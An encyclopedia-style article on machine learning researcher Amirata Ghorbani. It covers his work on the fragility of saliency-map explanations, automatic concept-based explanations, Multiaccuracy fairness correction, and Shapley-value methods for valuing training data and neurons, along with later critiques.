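# Amirata Ghorbani: education, research on data valuation and interpretability, and later career

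## Education, arrival at Stanford and the ideas behind the research

Amirata Ghorbani is a machine learning researcher who received a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford University in 2021. James Zou, a Stanford professor of biomedical data science, supervised Ghorbani's dissertation, *Model interpretation and data valuation for machine learning* (2021). Ghorbani's best-known papers are on the same two subjects. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces its outputs. Data valuation assigns each piece of training data a number that measures its contribution to a model's performance.

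*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can drastically alter the explanation of a model's answer without changing the answer. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed Data Shapley, a method for valuing data based on a rule from game theory for splitting a team's earnings. This work attracted readers outside the field because it bears on whether companies should pay people for their data. Zou suggested that the method could become a basis for such payments in *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

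### From signal processing to Stanford

dblp's *Amirata Ghorbani*, a page in an online bibliography of computer science, begins in 2017 with a signal-processing paper that Ghorbani wrote with Masoumeh Azghani and Farokh Marvasti. In *Blind iterative nonlinear distortion compensation based on thresholding* (2017), the three took on a fault in the electronics that turn a continuous signal into a series of numbers. Such devices can distort a signal nonlinearly. An amplifier may flatten the loudest peaks, for instance, and leave the quiet passages alone.

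The method is "blind", meaning it must undo the distortion without knowing its form. Many combinations of signal and distortion would produce the same recorded numbers, so the problem has no single solution without an added assumption. Azghani, Ghorbani and Marvasti assumed that the true signal is sparse, with nearly all its energy in a few components, such as a handful of frequencies. Distortion spreads energy into components that should be empty. Their algorithm uses a threshold to guess which components belong to the signal, adjusts the correction to reduce the energy in the others, and repeats both steps from the improved estimate. The evidence for the method comes from simulations, in which it did better than competing techniques on a range of distortions. The work has an early-access record from 2016, so it predates Ghorbani's first listed year with Zou.

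The public record does not show where Ghorbani took a first degree, or in what subject. Stanford's catalogue entry for the dissertation covers only the doctorate, and Ghorbani's GitHub page has code for five of the main papers but no biography. Ghorbani may have studied at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, but this is only a reasonable guess based on the signal-processing paper. Sharif's record of the paper has the university's name beside Azghani's, and dblp's *Farrokh Marvasti* page also gives Sharif as Marvasti's affiliation. However, Sharif's record gives no affiliation for Ghorbani, and people often write papers with colleagues at other universities.

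Zou's curriculum vitae lists ten PhD students, including Ghorbani, who started in 2017. Zou had become an assistant professor at Stanford in September 2016, after a Harvard doctorate in applied mathematics and two years at Microsoft Research, so Ghorbani was among Zou's first doctoral students. The list gives the same starting year for Abubakar Abid, Ruishan Liu and Martin Zhang. All four were in electrical engineering, where Zou holds a courtesy appointment. Students from computer science, statistics and chemistry followed over the next two years.

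The Zou Group describes its work as machine learning for "messy data in the wild", with a strong interest in genomics, health and biotechnology. Several of Ghorbani's co-authors were connected to the group. Abid and Ghorbani were joint first authors of the fragility paper, which appeared as a preprint in October 2017. Jaime Roquero Gimenez, from statistics, wrote with Ghorbani and Zou in 2018 on identifying the important features in a data set while limiting false discoveries. Bryan He, from computer science, worked with Ghorbani on two papers about heart ultrasound in 2020.

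### Classifiers, saliency maps and perturbations

Most of this research concerns supervised learning. A learning algorithm receives examples that each pair an input with the correct output, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with its diagnosis. The algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model's outputs fit the examples. Developers then measure the model's performance on a test set, which contains examples that were not used in training. A classifier is a model whose outputs are categories. An image classifier takes pixel values, computes a score for each category, and returns the category with the highest score.

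A modern classifier may have millions of parameters, and reading them gives a person little idea of why one photograph came out as "malignant". A saliency map is a common aid. It is a picture that scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the model's output, so that the important regions light up. The simplest way to make one uses the gradient, which measures how fast the winning category's score changes as each pixel changes. If $S(x)$ is that score for an image $x$, the saliency of pixel $j$ is

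$$I_j(x) = \frac{\left|\partial S(x)/\partial x_j\right|}{\sum_i \left|\partial S(x)/\partial x_i\right|}$$

The division makes the values for one image add up to 1. For example, if an image had only two pixels and the score were $3x_1 + x_2$, the gradients would be 3 and 1, and the pixels' values in the map would be 0.75 and 0.25.

Gradients have a known weakness called saturation. If a score rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient is zero for an input where the feature equals 2, and the map shows the feature as irrelevant although it produced the entire score. Integrated gradients addresses this by starting from a reference input, such as an average image, and adding up the gradients along the path from there to the real input. In the example, with a reference of 0, this attributes the whole score to the feature. DeepLIFT, another popular method,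 also compares the input with a reference, but traces the differences backwards through the network's layers. These methods can give different maps for the same image.

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to see. For images, researchers commonly limit the change in each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$ in either direction. Before 2017, researchers mainly used perturbations to make a network give a wrong answer. Ghorbani and colleagues instead asked what happens to the explanation of a network's answer when the answer stays the same.

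Their motivating example is a classifier that labels a pathology image malignant and a doctor who uses the saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy. If a second image looks identical and gets the same label, but its map highlights a different region, the doctor has no good reason to trust either map. An attacker who caused this deliberately could steer the biopsy away from the tumour, and checking only the labels would not reveal the attack.

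### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Data valuation traces a model's performance back to the examples that trained it, whereas saliency maps trace an output back to parts of the input. In a talk titled *Equitable Valuation of Data*, Ghorbani introduced the problem with the example of a company whose melanoma detector is 60% accurate. A hospital supplies more data, accuracy rises to 80%, and the company has to decide what to pay for the data.

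Write $D$ for the full training set and $V(S)$ for the performance of a model trained on some part $S$ of it. The obvious measure is leave-one-out, which values an item by the performance lost when it alone is removed:

$$V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})$$

In an example from Ghorbani's talk, removing one item lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.77, so the item's leave-one-out value is 0.03. The measure is easy to understand and needs only one extra round of training per item, but Zou told Stanford HAI that it misses interactions between data points. When two items carry much the same information, removing one barely changes accuracy while the other remains, so both get leave-one-out values near zero.

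The Shapley value takes those interactions into account. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, worked it out in 1951 for games in which players earn a joint reward, and the work contributed to a Nobel Prize in economics in 2012. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In other words, the players join the team one at a time, each receives whatever the reward rises by on joining, and the final payment is the average over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou put training data in the place of the players and performance in the place of the reward. For a training set of $n$ items, the value of item $i$ is

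$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is what item $i$ adds to a set $S$ that does not contain it. The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts all such sets of the same size as $S$. The formula therefore averages the item's contribution within each size and then across all sizes, from the empty set to all of $D$ except $i$.

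A case with two hospitals shows the difference. A model scores 50% with no data, 70% with hospital A's data alone, 70% with hospital B's alone, and 75% with both. Leave-one-out credits each hospital with 75 − 70 = 5 points. For the Shapley value there are only two orders to consider:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 points | 5 points |
| B, then A | 5 points | 20 points |
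| Average (Shapley value) | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |

The two Shapley values add up to the full gain of 25 points, while the leave-one-out values add up to only 10. If B's data were an exact copy of A's, so that both together still scored 70%, each hospital would have a leave-one-out value of zero and a Shapley value of 10 points. Leave-one-out values can also add up to more than the gain. If each hospital's data alone had scored 50% and the two together 75%, each hospital would have a leave-one-out value of 25 points, for a total of twice the actual gain.

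The usual argument that the Shapley value is fair rests on four conditions, which no other rule meets all at once:

- An item that never changes performance, whatever set it joins, gets zero.
- Two items that always make the same difference get the same value.
- When performance is a sum of separate scores, such as one per test patient, an item's value is the sum of its values for those scores.
- The values of all the items add up to the total gain.

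Ghorbani and Zou list every condition except the requirement that the values add up to the total gain. Leave-one-out satisfies all the conditions they list, because removing a useless item doesn't change the score, removing either of two interchangeable items changes it by the same amount, and the loss on a sum of scores is the sum of the losses. They are therefore wrong to write that leave-one-out breaks these conditions and that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiple, satisfies them. Leave-one-out does fail the requirement they omit, as the hospital example shows. That requirement matters more for dividing a fixed payment than for finding mislabelled examples, where the choice between the two measures depends on which one finds more of them.

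Even with all four conditions in place, an item's value can change from one use to the next, because it depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data. Zou told Stanford HAI, as an example, that blood sugar readings will be worth more than blood pressure readings to a model that predicts diabetes, but that the ranking might well flip for heart disease. Hospital A's 12.5 points would also change if a third hospital joined.

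The other difficulty is computation, because the formula uses every possible subset of the data and each subset requires its own trained model. Two hospitals require four scores, including one for no data, but 20 hospitals require 1,048,576, and a training set of a thousand patients is far too large for an exact calculation. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the value by adding the data in many random orders and averaging what each item contributes.

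## Fragile explanations, visual concepts and fairness audits, 2017 to 2019

Ghorbani's research with Zou began with interpretability, about eighteen months before their first paper on data valuation. The fragility paper, written with Abid, came first, and dblp lists it as a 2019 AAAI conference paper. Two other papers from these years also dealt with what a user can learn about a trained classifier. One explains a classifier through visual concepts, and the other finds and corrects a classifier's systematic mistakes about groups of people.

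### How the attack works

Ghorbani and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. Let $I(x)$ be the explanation for image $x$, and let $D$ measure the difference between two explanations. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

with the predicted label unchanged. Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any pixel value.

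The attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase $D$, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, and reduces any change that exceeds the allowed limit. The experiments repeated this 300 times per image. The attacker then discards any of the 300 resulting images whose label has changed and, from the rest, keeps the one whose explanation has changed most.

This search is difficult on many image networks because they use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The score of such a network is made of linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each piece, so the attacker can't tell from it which way to change the image. Ghorbani and colleagues computed the steps on a copy of the network that replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth function, and then tested the resulting images on the original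 network.

They tried three versions of the attack. The top-k attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were initially most important. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses. As a baseline, they randomly moved each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and a ready-made network called SqueezeNet. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. They measured the change by comparing the pixels' order of importance before and after the attack, using the rank correlation between the two orders and the overlap between their top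 1,000 pixels.

Even random changes affected these measures substantially. Random changes with $\epsilon = 8$, about 3% of the usual brightness range of 0 to 255, left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 on average for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks were far more effective than random changes. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. The targeted attack has no average result because each image needs its own target region, so the evidence consists of examples. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck without changing the label.

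The figure for random changes makes the maps look less stable than they are. Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only small patches. The overlap measure counts a pixel as lost even when its importance has only moved to a neighbouring pixel. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) criticise the standard measures for this in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* and propose versions that account for pixel location. The criticism applies less to the mass-centre attack, which shifts the whole map.

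Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain an output by identifying the training examples that affected it most. They retrained the last layer of a larger network on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. After a single-step attack with $\epsilon = 8$, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five on average. The influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, whereas random changes of about the same size lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8. In one case, the attack made the network more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses.

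### Curvature as the cause

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the effect to the curvature of the network's score $S$. For a small perturbation, the change in the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its map never moves.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" uses a simple model to show why explanations of image classifications are so vulnerable to attack. The model passes a weighted sum of the pixel values through a nonlinear function $g$, giving $S = g(w^\top x)$. A small change $\delta$ to the image produces a relative change of $w^\top\delta \cdot g''/g'$ in each pixel's gradient. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.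 When the weights are similar in size and their squares add up to 1, that sum is about the square root of the number of inputs. This is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Consistent with this, explanations were harder to attack on CIFAR-10 than on larger images.

However, this model cannot produce the effect measured in the experiments. All its gradients change by the same factor, so a map whose values always add up to 1 does not change. The map can change shape only if the network has at least two units with different weights. The paper's appendix analyses a two-layer network of this kind, in which the direction that most changes the explanation generally differs from the direction that most changes the score. An attacker can therefore change the explanation without changing the label.

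### Is the method at fault, or the network?

Suppose a network's score is the larger of two pixel values. The images (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) both score 1.01, but the saliency map gives all the importance to the first pixel for the first image and to the second pixel for the second image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same mechanism in ReLU networks, where the score changes continuously across the boundary between two linear pieces but the explanation jumps.

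Both maps in the example are correct, since each gives the true effect of a tiny change to its own image. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their results the same way, writing that the methods are not broken and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. This is a sound defence of the gradient as a measurement, but a doctor with a saliency map wants to know which evidence led to the diagnosis, and a method that is exact about tiny changes can still answer that question poorly. In the example, "only the first pixel matters" stops being true once that pixel falls by more than 0.01.

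If the network were the whole cause, a better method applied to the same network would not help. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found that it does. They first strengthened the attack, making the explanation match a map of their choice. Their algorithm searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

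where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ the target map, $g$ the network's output and $\gamma$ a weight that balances the two aims. They could give a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat. The attack worked on six explanation methods, with 100 images for each, and never changed the classification.

They then proved that the change in a gradient map is at most the greatest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface of constant output. To reduce the curvature, they replaced the ReLUs with a gentle softplus when computing the explanation, leaving the network that makes the predictions unchanged. This largely restored the original maps, and the smoothed explanations were also much harder to attack directly. An explanation's fragility therefore depends on the method used to compute it as well as on the network's curvature.

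Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests confuse the two sources of instability. They found that, by one common measure, integrated gradients was the least stable explanation method on a well-trained CIFAR-10 network but the fourth most stable on a badly trained one. Their alternative uses a separate network to generate similar images that get nearly the same score, and compares the original image only with those. It ranked the methods in the same order on well-trained and badly trained networks.

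The new measure does not fully separate method from network either. The two images in the example above have identical scores, so the measure would treat the jump as instability in the gradient method, although the kink in the network causes it. Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but the least faithful to what the network used. Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method, since a map that never changed would get a perfect stability score.

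### Defences

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) proposed an early defence that changed how networks are trained. It tested these networks with Ghorbani's attacks and found their explanations consistently more stable than those of ordinary networks. The benefit of adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its label under perturbation, is less certain. Kamath and colleagues found that it made explanations more stable on small datasets but not on larger ones. Reducing curvature has more support. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) found that it also helped explanations stay stable when the training data changed.

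More recent work by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offers guarantees for individual pixels. They compute maps for 100 copies of an image, each with random noise added. They certify a pixel if it falls on the same side of an importance threshold often enough to rule out a change under any sufficiently small perturbation. They tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers. Simple and integrated gradients had almost no certifiable pixels when computed at the input. The best results came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect, and from layer-wise relevance propagation, from which DeepLIFT developed.

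These guarantees cover much smaller changes than Ghorbani's attacks. The main results hold for perturbations with a length of 0.10, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) gives guarantees for influence functions, but against shifts in the training data rather than edits to a test image.

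Doubts of this kind have also raised interest in networks with explanations built into their structure, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The survey cautions that these networks' internal scores can still reflect accidental correlations unless the design rules them out. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) raises a similar problem with defences that only stabilise the map, because a very stable map can still point to a misleading region.

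### Concepts in place of pixels

Even with a stable saliency map, people have to work out what the bright pixels have in common. Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain, and colleagues had found that people shown identical saliency maps confidently drew opposite conclusions. Ghorbani worked with Kim and James Wexler during an internship at Google Brain. Their first preprint, in February 2019, lists only the three of them, and Zou joined for the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year.

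Concept-based explanations use things people recognise, such as wheels or stripes. Kim's earlier method, TCAV, required a person to supply examples of each concept, so it could only test ideas that someone had already had. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which finds the concepts itself in three steps:

1. **Segment.** ACE takes 50 images of one class and cuts each into about 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
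2. **Cluster.** It passes every piece through the network and groups those with similar internal activations. It then drops the outliers and any group that comes from only a few images.
3. **Score.** It gives each group a TCAV score, the fraction of the class's images for which nudging the activations towards the concept raises the class score.

Thirty people tested whether the groups made sense. They correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They judged a concept's segments more meaningful than random segments from the same class in 95.6% of cases, though random segments are a fairly weak comparison. They agreed less on what the concepts were. On average, 56% of participants described a concept with the most common word or a synonym.

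Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the concepts' importance on 1,000 new images. With the five highest-scoring concepts alone, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. They also pasted pieces of each class's top four concepts at random onto a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still named the right class more than 80% of the time, so it needed little of the object's structure.

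Some of the concepts revealed shortcuts. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them.

ACE groups pieces of images by how similar the network's activations are, so a person may not see what the pieces in a group have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues reported a few incoherent groups, though none among the five most important for any class, and some apparent duplicates, such as three kinds of ocean surface. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) points out that ACE and similar methods handle only images, and develops concepts for text instead. Ghorbani and colleagues had already acknowledged limiting ACE to images, which are easy to cut into meaningful pieces.

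### Multiaccuracy

ACE can expose a shortcut but does not correct it. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) had aimed to correct classifiers that are accurate overall but often wrong about a minority. This Kim is Michael P. Kim, then also at Stanford. The paper started from the Gender Shades study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial systems for classifying gender from faces were much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men.

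Multiaccuracy requires a model's errors to average out to about zero in every group that a given set of tests can pick out. If $f(x)$ is the model's output, $y(x)$ the true label (0 or 1) and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of tests, then for every test $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y(x))\big] \le \alpha$$

A test can be as simple as a function that equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The average is over the whole population, so small groups are less protected. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a group that makes up 2% of the population could still have an average error of 0.5.

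The auditor is a simple learning algorithm that receives a small set of labelled examples and tries to predict the model's errors from the inputs. If it succeeds, it has found a pattern in the mistakes, even without data on race or gender. The correction procedure runs the auditor on all the examples, then separately on those the original model labelled 0 and those it labelled 1. It takes the strongest pattern $h$ and multiplies the model's outputs by a factor proportional to $e^{-\eta h(x)}$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. This lowers outputs that were too high and raises those that were too low. The cycle repeats until the auditor finds no error pattern above $\alpha$. The procedure needs access only to the model's outputs, so a customer could use it to correct a commercial system.

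In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a gender classifier on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They audited it with 855 faces from the more balanced Gender Shades collection and tested it on 415 others. The last column of the table shows the results of retraining the network's final two layers on the same 855 faces, which does require access to the network's internals.

| Error rate (%) | Original | Corrected | Retrained |
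|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The correction removed more than two thirds of the errors on dark-skinned women but increased errors on men. On a second face collection, the error rate also fell for women, from 23.1% to 11.3%, and rose for men, from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues report that the overall error rate there fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but their figures for women and men imply that it fell only to about 4.9%.

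These increases matter because Kim and colleagues advertise a "do-no-harm" guarantee. Their theorem allows a group's error to reach three times its original level plus a margin, but they write that they expect no increase in practice. Error fell in every group they list in the tests on income and simulated disease, but it rose for men in the face tests.

The method can correct only the errors its auditor can find, which depends on how the inputs are represented. In the face tests, the auditor used a compressed version of each photograph made by a separate network, and the error for dark-skinned women was 12.5%. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier's own last two layers instead, the error was 13.6% with one and 17.0% with the other. They suggest that the classifier had kept less information about features such as skin colour because it was trained only to tell men from women, on unbalanced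 data.

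## Putting a value on training data and on neurons, 2019 to 2021

Multiaccuracy looks for patterns in a classifier's mistakes but does not trace them back to the training data. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou presented at the ICML conference in 2019, gives each training example a value, which is negative if the example tends to make the model worse. In 2020 they worked with Michael P. Kim to extend the idea to data outside a fixed training set. They also extended it that year to the internal units of a neural network.

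Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both satisfy the three fairness conditions that Ghorbani and Zou list. They belong to a wider family of rules, called semivalues, described in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026). A semivalue averages an item's contributions to sets of each size and combines these averages using fixed weights. The Shapley value weights all sizes equally, while leave-one-out counts only the largest. The three conditions do not determine which weights are right, so the case for Data Shapley depends largely on how useful its values are.

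### Estimating the values

Ghorbani and Zou developed two estimators to avoid training a model on every subset of the data. Truncated Monte Carlo works with any learning algorithm:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retrain the model each time, and credit each example with the change in test performance.
3. Once performance is within a small tolerance of what the full training set achieves, stop and credit the remaining examples with zero.
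4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each example's credits until the averages settle.

Stopping early is reasonable because adding one more example to a large training set makes little difference. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by measuring how much the score varies when they resample the test examples, since smaller differences are mostly noise. On simulated data, the ranking from only the first quarter of each order had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from full orders. For sets of 4 to 14 examples, where they could calculate the exact values, the correlation between estimated and exact values was at least 0.98. Even so, a single order of 1,000 examples can require 1,000 rounds of training, and the averages need many orders.

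Gradient Shapley replaces the repeated training with one quick pass through the data. It starts from random parameters $\theta_0$, takes the examples in random order and makes one update for each:

$$\theta_j = \theta_{j-1} - \alpha \nabla L(z_j;\theta_{j-1}), \qquad \text{credit for } z_j = V(\theta_j) - V(\theta_{j-1})$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss (its error on an example), $\alpha$ is the step size and $V$ is test performance. This method needs much less computation, but it measures the data's value to a lightly trained model. The two estimators had a correlation of 0.86 on breast cancer data and only 0.57 on flower photographs.

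### Wrong labels, patients and skin lesions

Ghorbani and Zou tested whether low values point to wrong labels by mislabelling 600 of 3,000 messages in a spam collection, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 clothing images. They then inspected the examples in each dataset from the lowest value upwards. Data Shapley found the errors with fewer inspections than leave-one-out in all three. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers but little better than random inspection on the other two.

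The next test used 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health database, half of whom later developed breast cancer. A second set of the same size covered skin cancer. Simple models predicted breast cancer with 68.7% accuracy and skin cancer with 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the most valuable patients from the training data first sharply reduced accuracy on a separate group of patients, while removing the least valuable first improved it. Ghorbani and Zou also trained a model to predict patients' value from their records, and used it to choose new patients from a pool of 2,000. Accuracy rose faster than when they chose patients at random or by leave-one-out.

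Data Shapley can also value whole sources of data. Among 22 Biobank centres, Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that Nottingham's patients were unusual. Their reason was that age strongly predicted the disease in the full population, but in Nottingham they found no significant age difference between patients with and without it. This is weak evidence, since a real difference is easier to miss in one centre than in 22 combined.

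For the skin-lesion test, Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 images of seven kinds of lesion through Google image search, expecting many to be mislabelled or irrelevant. They valued each image by its effect on accuracy on 400 expert-labelled photographs. After they deleted the images with negative values and gave more weight to the most valuable ones, accuracy on 400 other expert-labelled photographs rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. Random guessing would give about 14%. The method needed the first 400 expert labels to achieve this gain, and they give no figure for a model trained directly on those photographs.

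### The parallel work of Ruoxi Jia

Ruoxi Jia, then at Berkeley, proposed the same use of the Shapley value that year. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao et al., 2019) was motivated by the need to divide profits among data contributors and set compensation after data breaches. Jia's group focused on faster approximation algorithms, while Ghorbani and Zou put more effort into showing what can be learned about data quality from the values. Later researchers usually credit both groups.

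Jia's group then showed, in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019), how to calculate data values exactly for models that classify an input by the labels of the most similar training examples. Such models need no training, and only the closest examples affect each answer, so the calculation can avoid scoring subsets. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, refined how the method scores a model and found that the new version detected mislabelled data better on most datasets.

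### Values for data outside the training set

Because a Data Shapley value depends on the rest of the training set, a seller's figure may mean little to a buyer who owns other data. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, addressed this by averaging over the training sets that an example might join. For an example $z$, a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and training sets of size $m$, the distributional Shapley value is

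$$\nu(z) = \mathbb{E}_{B \sim \mathcal{D}^{m-1}}\big[\phi(z;\, B \cup \{z\})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the ordinary Data Shapley value and $B$ is a random set of $m-1$ other examples. They proved that this equals the average improvement from adding $z$ to a random set whose size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $m-1$.

Their first stability result is that similar examples get similar values. Suppose that replacing $z$ with $z'$ in a training set of size $k$ changes performance by at most $\beta(k)$ times the distance $d(z,z')$ between them. Then

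$$|\nu(z) - \nu(z')| \le \mathbb{E}_k[\beta(k)]\; d(z,z')$$

with $k$ drawn evenly from 1 to $m$. A second theorem limits how much a value can change when the data distribution shifts, but it is less useful for large training sets. If $\beta(k) = c/k$, the limit approaches $2c$ times the distance between the two distributions, however large $m$ is. The values themselves shrink as $m$ grows. With performance measured from 0 to 1 and 1,000 examples, the average value is at most 0.001, so the theorem says little about a single example unless the distributions are almost identical.

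The first result also reduces the computation needed, because a developer can value a sample of the data and estimate the rest from similar examples. Together with using small training sets more often, this sped up the calculation 500-fold, enough to value 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Ghorbani and colleagues then simulated sales in which a broker set prices without seeing the buyers' data. The broker's and buyers' rankings of individual examples generally agreed well, though the correlation was sometimes only about 0.6. The broker and buyers agreed more closely on the value of a whole batch. The method therefore suits bulk sales better than payments to individuals, and it requires the buyer's data to resemble the broker's.

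### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the same rule to the units of a trained network instead of to training examples. The units they valued were filters, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in an image. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A filter's value is the accuracy lost when it is removed, averaged over random orders of removal.

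Inception-v3, the main network they studied, has 17,216 filters, so they used two shortcuts. They stopped working through each removal order once accuracy fell below a threshold, since removing more filters from a broken network reveals little. They also kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and continued sampling only filters whose interval contained the 100th-largest value, since the others were clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, this multi-armed bandit method reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. Early stopping saved roughly another factor of ten.

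Removing the ten most valuable filters reduced Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 left it no better than guessing. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that training with dropout, which randomly disables units, would make a network rely more evenly on its filters. A second face classifier they trained this way was more robust, but removing its top 30 filters still destroyed its performance.

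Ghorbani and Zou also used the values to repair networks without retraining. In a gender classifier, they removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on the Gender Shades faces. Accuracy for dark-skinned women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. In another test, they removed 16 filters from Inception-v3 to defend against an attack that changes the network's answers. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the repair could design a new attack.

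These values measure how much a finished network relies on a filter. They do not show that the network needed that filter to learn the task, because the remaining filters are not retrained when others are removed. Ghorbani and Zou thought that even brief retraining for each subset of filters would take too much computation. The NeurIPS review summary for *Neuron Shapley* (2020) praises the combination of techniques but calls its novelty limited and requests more comparisons. The reviewers all supported acceptance, but only weakly.

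### Why the most valuable data can be a poor selection

A natural use of Data Shapley is to keep the examples with the highest values, but this works inconsistently. Wang, Yang and colleagues, including Zou, explain why with an example in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024). Three suppliers offer data, and a test set covers three kinds of case equally. In one scenario, each supplier has data on a different kind. In the other, suppliers 1 and 2 have data on the same two kinds, and supplier 3 has data on the third. A model gets a case right only if its training data includes that kind.

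| | All different | Suppliers 1 and 2 the same |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each supplier | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Accuracy with suppliers 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Accuracy with suppliers 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The values are identical in both scenarios, so a buyer cannot learn from them that the second pair is better in one. Wang and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any set of values and any two different selections of data. The first selection is better under some pattern of performance consistent with those values, and the second is better under another. Without further assumptions, choosing data by value is no more reliable than guessing.

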